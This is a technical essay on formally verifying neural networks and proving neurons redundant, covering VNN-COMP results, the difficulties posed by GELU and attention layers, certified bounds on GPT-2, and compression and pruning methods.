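The best tools are becoming more alike. They compute linear bounds on a graphics processor and, where the bounds are too loose, split the problem into cases. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next competition for 24–25 July 2026 in Lisbon, so the 2025 ranking may already be out of date.

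The 2025 competition included large networks, but some of the problems varied only a few inputs, so verifiers can't necessarily prove everything an auditor might want to know about networks of that size. Some of the problems for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, change a single pixel. Another benchmark includes networks of up to 68 million parameters but varies only five inputs, and a third has networks of up to 67 million parameters and two inputs. The main-track image classifiers with thousands of varying inputs mostly had between 0.1 and 7 million parameters.

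The number of inputs matters because splitting their ranges is one of the main ways to tighten loose bounds. Like slicing, this becomes impractical when there are many inputs. PyRAT, for example, splits input ranges on smaller problems but splits on neuron states in larger ReLU networks.

One benchmark, Relusplitter, does the opposite of redundancy removal. It turns stable neurons into unstable ones without changing what the network computes, in order to make a property harder to verify. Take the neuron max(0, x + 1), which is always active for x from 0 to 1. On that domain, its value equals

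1.5 + max(0, x − 0.5) − max(0, 0.5 − x).

Both new neurons switch at x = 0.5, so the verifier now has two undecided neurons where it had none. If such neurons make verification harder, removing them should make it easier, although a verifier would still have to find them.

The competition also showed that whether an answer is correct can depend on rounding. The organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, the number of wrong answers or missing counterexamples rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 2 to 20 for CORA. A claim of exact equivalence allows no tolerance, so it is especially exposed to this problem. The organisers hope eventually to require certificates for UNSAT answers.

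### Neurons with no linear phase

A better verifier can only find redundancy that exists. Serra and colleagues found almost no stable neurons in networks trained without ℓ1 regularisation, even those small enough to analyse completely. Most language models can't have stable neurons in the strict sense, because their neurons don't use ReLU.

GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function that multiplies a neuron's summed input z by the probability that a standard normal random number is below z. The output is close to 0 for very negative z (GELU(−3) ≈ −0.004) and close to z for large positive z (GELU(3) ≈ 2.996). But GELU is not exactly linear over any range of z, so there is no range in which the neuron is exactly off or passes z on unchanged.

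A GELU neuron can be nearly stable. If its input sum never rises above −5, its output stays within about 0.0000014 of 0. If the sum never falls below 5, the output stays within the same distance of the sum. Deleting the first kind of neuron, or folding the second into the next layer, gives ε-equivalence, though the error bound can grow quickly in later layers.

In GELU networks, exact duplicates can still merge, but neurons that are only proportional can't, because GELU(2z) is not 2 × GELU(z). Many newer models use SwiGLU, in which a neuron computes two sums, passes the first through a smooth function and multiplies the result by the second. Doubling the second sum doubles the neuron's output exactly, so two SwiGLU neurons can merge if their first sums are equal and their second sums are proportional.

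### Attention and normalisation

Attention adds two more nonlinear steps. It multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, then uses softmax to turn the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1.

Ordinary bounds lose information at both steps. If two factors both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, their product is x², which lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic does not track that the factors are equal, so it gives a range of −1 to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by carrying polynomials in shared unknowns through the attention calculation, which keeps the product as x².

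They also use the fact that the weights add up to 1. Suppose the weights on three tokens lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to both be 0.5, so they don't prove that the first token gets the most attention. But the three lower bounds add up to 1, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Layer normalisation is another difficulty. It subtracts the mean from a list of values and divides by their standard deviation, so a change in one value affects all the others. If someone removes a neuron whose output was not exactly 0, the error spreads to every value that the next layer receives.

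However, normalisation also limits the values it outputs, whatever the input. Before any learned scaling, the squares of its d output values add up to at most d. Zhang and colleagues use this to show that no single value can exceed √(d − 1), which is about 27.7 for the 768 values in GPT-2 Small. The same fact gives a stability test for a ReLU neuron directly after a normalisation layer. If the squares of the neuron's weights add up to L², its weighted sum can't exceed 27.7 × L plus its bias. With L = 0.5, a bias below −13.9 would prove that no text activates the neuron. The test is very coarse because it allows for values that no text produces.

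### Text has no natural input domain

A fixed pixel range covers every possible image, but text has no equivalent. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about 4 × 10³⁷ sequences of eight tokens, too many to check one by one. The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. A verifier could use a box that contains all the embeddings, but most points in the box would correspond to no token. The verifier would count a neuron as unstable even if it switched only at those points, just as it does for images when a neuron switches only on random noise.

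Most work on transformers instead allows small changes to the embeddings of one text. Liu and colleagues use ReLU-based bounds to look for the largest change that provably leaves the prediction the same. If the region covered by these changes is small enough, it may contain no other text, and a proof that a neuron is redundant there then applies only to the original text. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the change needed to reach the nearest different token.

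Sentences with similar meanings can define larger regions. Zhang and colleagues tried a region that contains five paraphrases of equal length. The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP uses a language model to turn each rewording of a sentence into a list of 30 numbers, then draws the smallest box that contains all the lists. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The proof covers only the classifier, which has 128 hidden neurons, and not the language model. Another rewording may also fall outside the box.

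A third option is a finite list of inputs, which a program can check individually, though the guarantee then covers only those inputs. The release that accompanies *Towards Verifiable Transformers* includes a verification record for each input and a digital fingerprint of the GPT-2 version used, so others can confirm which model the records describe.

### The largest transformers so far

The vision transformers in VNN-COMP 2025 had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. Zhang and colleagues went much further, to GPT-2 Medium with 355 million parameters. For attention, they tried to prove that a head keeps giving the most weight to the same token. They compared the share of cases they certified with the share in which an extensive search found no counterexample:

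| Model | Property | Largest change | Certified | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | Same sentiment label | 0.002 | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-2 Small, first layer | Same most-attended token | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 Small, second layer | Same most-attended token | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 Medium, second layer | Same most-attended token | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
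| GPT-2 Small, whole model | Same next token, among the 20 likeliest | 0.002 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Including the whole vocabulary lowered the last figure from 90% to 40%. Each example took about 22 seconds for the second layer of GPT-2 Small and about 2,700 seconds for the second layer of GPT-2 Medium, even though GPT-2 Medium has fewer than three times as many parameters.

Beyond the first layer, the results depend on a sampled estimate of error, so they are not strict proofs. The method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation around the input and adds an allowance for the error. Zhang and colleagues set this allowance by multiplying the sampled estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They call the results sound and found no counterexample in 450 cases, but samples can miss the worst error. They also derive a bound that is always valid, but on a small test model it was at least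 75 times as large as the sampled estimate, which explains why they preferred the estimate.

None of these properties shows that a component is redundant. To prove redundancy, a verifier would have to compare the model with a copy that lacks the component, over an input region large enough to matter.

### Exact changes to the weights of language models

Some exact transformations work on language models because they follow from algebra and need no search over inputs. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (Koike-Akino, 2026) uses them to make model files smaller. The method reorders neurons, multiplies some weights by a power of two while dividing others to compensate, and makes similar changes inside attention layers. Multiplying by a power of two normally causes no rounding because computers store numbers in binary. After each change, the method runs an ordinary file compressor,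 Zstandard, and keeps the change if the file gets smaller.

For example, in a SwiGLU neuron, a weight of 0.5 in the second sum and an outgoing weight of 4 can become 1 and 2. If 1 and 2 are already common in the file, the new version takes less space.

On SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, the exact changes saved 14,416 bytes out of about 208.5 million, or 0.007%. On the 360-million-parameter version they saved 14,205 bytes, so the saving did not grow with the model. The saving also depended on the compressor. With ZipNN, which is designed for neural networks, the exact changes saved only 256 bytes on the 135M model.

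Allowing small changes in behaviour saved far more space. Koike-Akino rounded weights or set small ones to 0, and kept a change if the model's next-token predictions on sample text stayed close enough to the original's. This reduced the compressed file by up to 20.8% for SmolLM2-135M and 23.4% for SmolLM2-360M. A more limited set of changes reduced the Qwen3-0.6B file by 4.8%. The last small reductions in size added the most prediction error. On SmolLM2-360M, going from a 23.34% reduction to 23.41% meant that perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 5.02% instead of 2.35% on one language test.

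Reordering and rescaling neurons doesn't change how many there are, so the experiment measures only how much storage these symmetries can save. The tiny exact saving therefore doesn't mean that these models have few redundant neurons. The larger savings are supported by evidence from sample text, with no guarantee for other text.

### A theorem that small networks exist

Wang, Wang and Ziyin (2026), in *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks*, prove that some wide networks can be approximated by much narrower networks of the same depth. The error bound holds for every input in a bounded domain. The proof applies to smooth activation functions such as tanh and GELU but not to ReLU.

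The idea is to keep some of a layer's neurons and choose new outgoing weights so that the layer's contribution has the same value and derivatives at one point. Consider

tanh(0.1x) + tanh(0.2x) + tanh(0.3x)

for x between −1 and 1. The function is 0 at x = 0 and has a slope of 0.6 there. The single term 3 tanh(0.2x) has the same value and slope, and it is never off by more than about 0.004. Keeping two neurons makes it possible to match the third derivative as well. The result, 2.25 tanh(0.1x) + 1.25 tanh(0.3x), is off by at most about 0.00004.

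For a network with n inputs, matching all derivatives up to order k requires at most (n + k)! / (n! k!) neurons per layer, however many the layer had originally. The error shrinks by a constant factor each time k rises by 1, as long as the inputs stay within a radius set by the network's weights and activation function. The constants in the error bound also depend on the weights, so very wide networks with large weights may need a higher k. Wang and colleagues note that the theorem applies to one fixed network and doesn't establish a common width for a whole family of ever wider ones.

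The proof comes with an explicit algorithm that needs no training data. It builds a table of each neuron's derivatives and uses linear algebra to find a small enough set of neurons. Whether this is practical depends almost entirely on the number of inputs:

| Inputs | Derivatives matched up to order | Neurons per layer at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 231 |
| 5 | 3 | 56 |
| 5 | 20 | 53,130 |
| 784 | 2 | 308,505 |

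With two inputs, a layer of 10,000 neurons could shrink to 231 with a very small error. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, the maximum number of neurons left after third-order matching already exceeds the 50 in each layer. For a small greyscale image, the maximum is over 300,000 even with second-order matching. The theorem gives a smaller maximum if the network depends only on a few combinations of its inputs, but this must hold exactly. The method could therefore suit small controllers with smooth activations, but it gives no useful guarantee for ordinary image classifiers or language models.

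### Larger networks without proofs

Heuristic methods avoid most of these limits because they need only the network's values on sample inputs. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (Wang, 2026) applies one such method to models ranging from LeNet, an early digit classifier, to decoder-only language models. The method links neurons that respond similarly before the activation function, links them again based on their responses after it, and compares the two patterns of links. Neurons whose links contribute little to the main differences get a low score. The method removes these neurons over several rounds, recalculating the scores each time, and retrains the final network once.

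Wang tested the score on LeNet-5 by removing small groups of neurons or channels without retraining. Removing high-scoring groups lowered accuracy by 0.72 percentage points more than removing low-scoring ones. So the score is informative on average, but a low score doesn't prove that a neuron is redundant. Retraining after removal changes the remaining weights, so the final network is no longer the original with some parts missing.

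Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026), in *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, merge neurons without retraining. They studied MNIST classifiers with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, using the sigmoid activation function, a smooth curve from 0 to 1. To merge two neurons, the method can average their outputs on each sample, calculate the weighted input sum that would produce that average, and fit new incoming weights to those sums. For outputs of 0.5 and 0.8, the average is 0.65, which requires a sum of about 0.62. In their tests, weights were more useful than sample values for choosing which neurons to merge, but less useful for constructing the merged neuron. Sample values may therefore help an approximate merging method whose result a verifier checks afterwards.

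Test accuracy can hide the damage that such methods do. Serra and colleagues cite research showing that pruning can harm some classes far more than others while average accuracy barely changes. Exact compression can't cause such harm on its domain. In a transformer with 1,218 parameters and two attention heads per layer, Zhang and colleagues found that removing either of two heads left ordinary accuracy at 100%. When an attacker could alter the embeddings slightly, networks pruned using their certificates averaged 84.5% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for networks pruned by a common gradient-based rule. They regard this as a minimal demonstration and don't know whether it carries over to real language models.

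### Training for provable redundancy

Since ordinary training leaves little exact redundancy, developers could train networks to have more of it. The best evidence that this need not reduce accuracy comes from ℓ1 regularisation. Serra and colleagues tested 21 combinations of dataset and architecture, and some level of regularisation improved accuracy in 17 of them. In 14 of those 17, including all seven MNIST architectures, the more accurate networks could also lose neurons without changing their output.

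Beyond a moderate level, more redundancy lowers accuracy. Among the compressible CIFAR-10 networks with two layers of 100 neurons, the number of neurons left after compression accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Stronger regularisation also made the search for stable neurons considerably slower, perhaps because more neurons then need a proof.

A trade-off is likely because a network whose neurons are all stable on the domain computes a single linear formula there. A network needs some unstable neurons to compute anything more complex, so training can push towards stability only where the task doesn't require a neuron to switch.

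Developers could also choose parts that are easier to verify. For the vision transformers in VNN-COMP, the α,β-CROWN team replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which in a trained network only multiplies each value by one constant and adds another. They also used few layers and attention heads, and trained the models to resist small changes to the image. The two models classified 59.8% and 62.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. These scores don't show how much each choice reduced accuracy, because the models were also very small.

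To measure the loss in performance properly, researchers would need to train one language model normally and another with ReLU neurons and a penalty that encourages stability, using the same data and computation. They should also train a third model that starts at the reduced size. If the third model performs as well as the compressed second model, training a larger network and proving part of it redundant has not improved size or accuracy.
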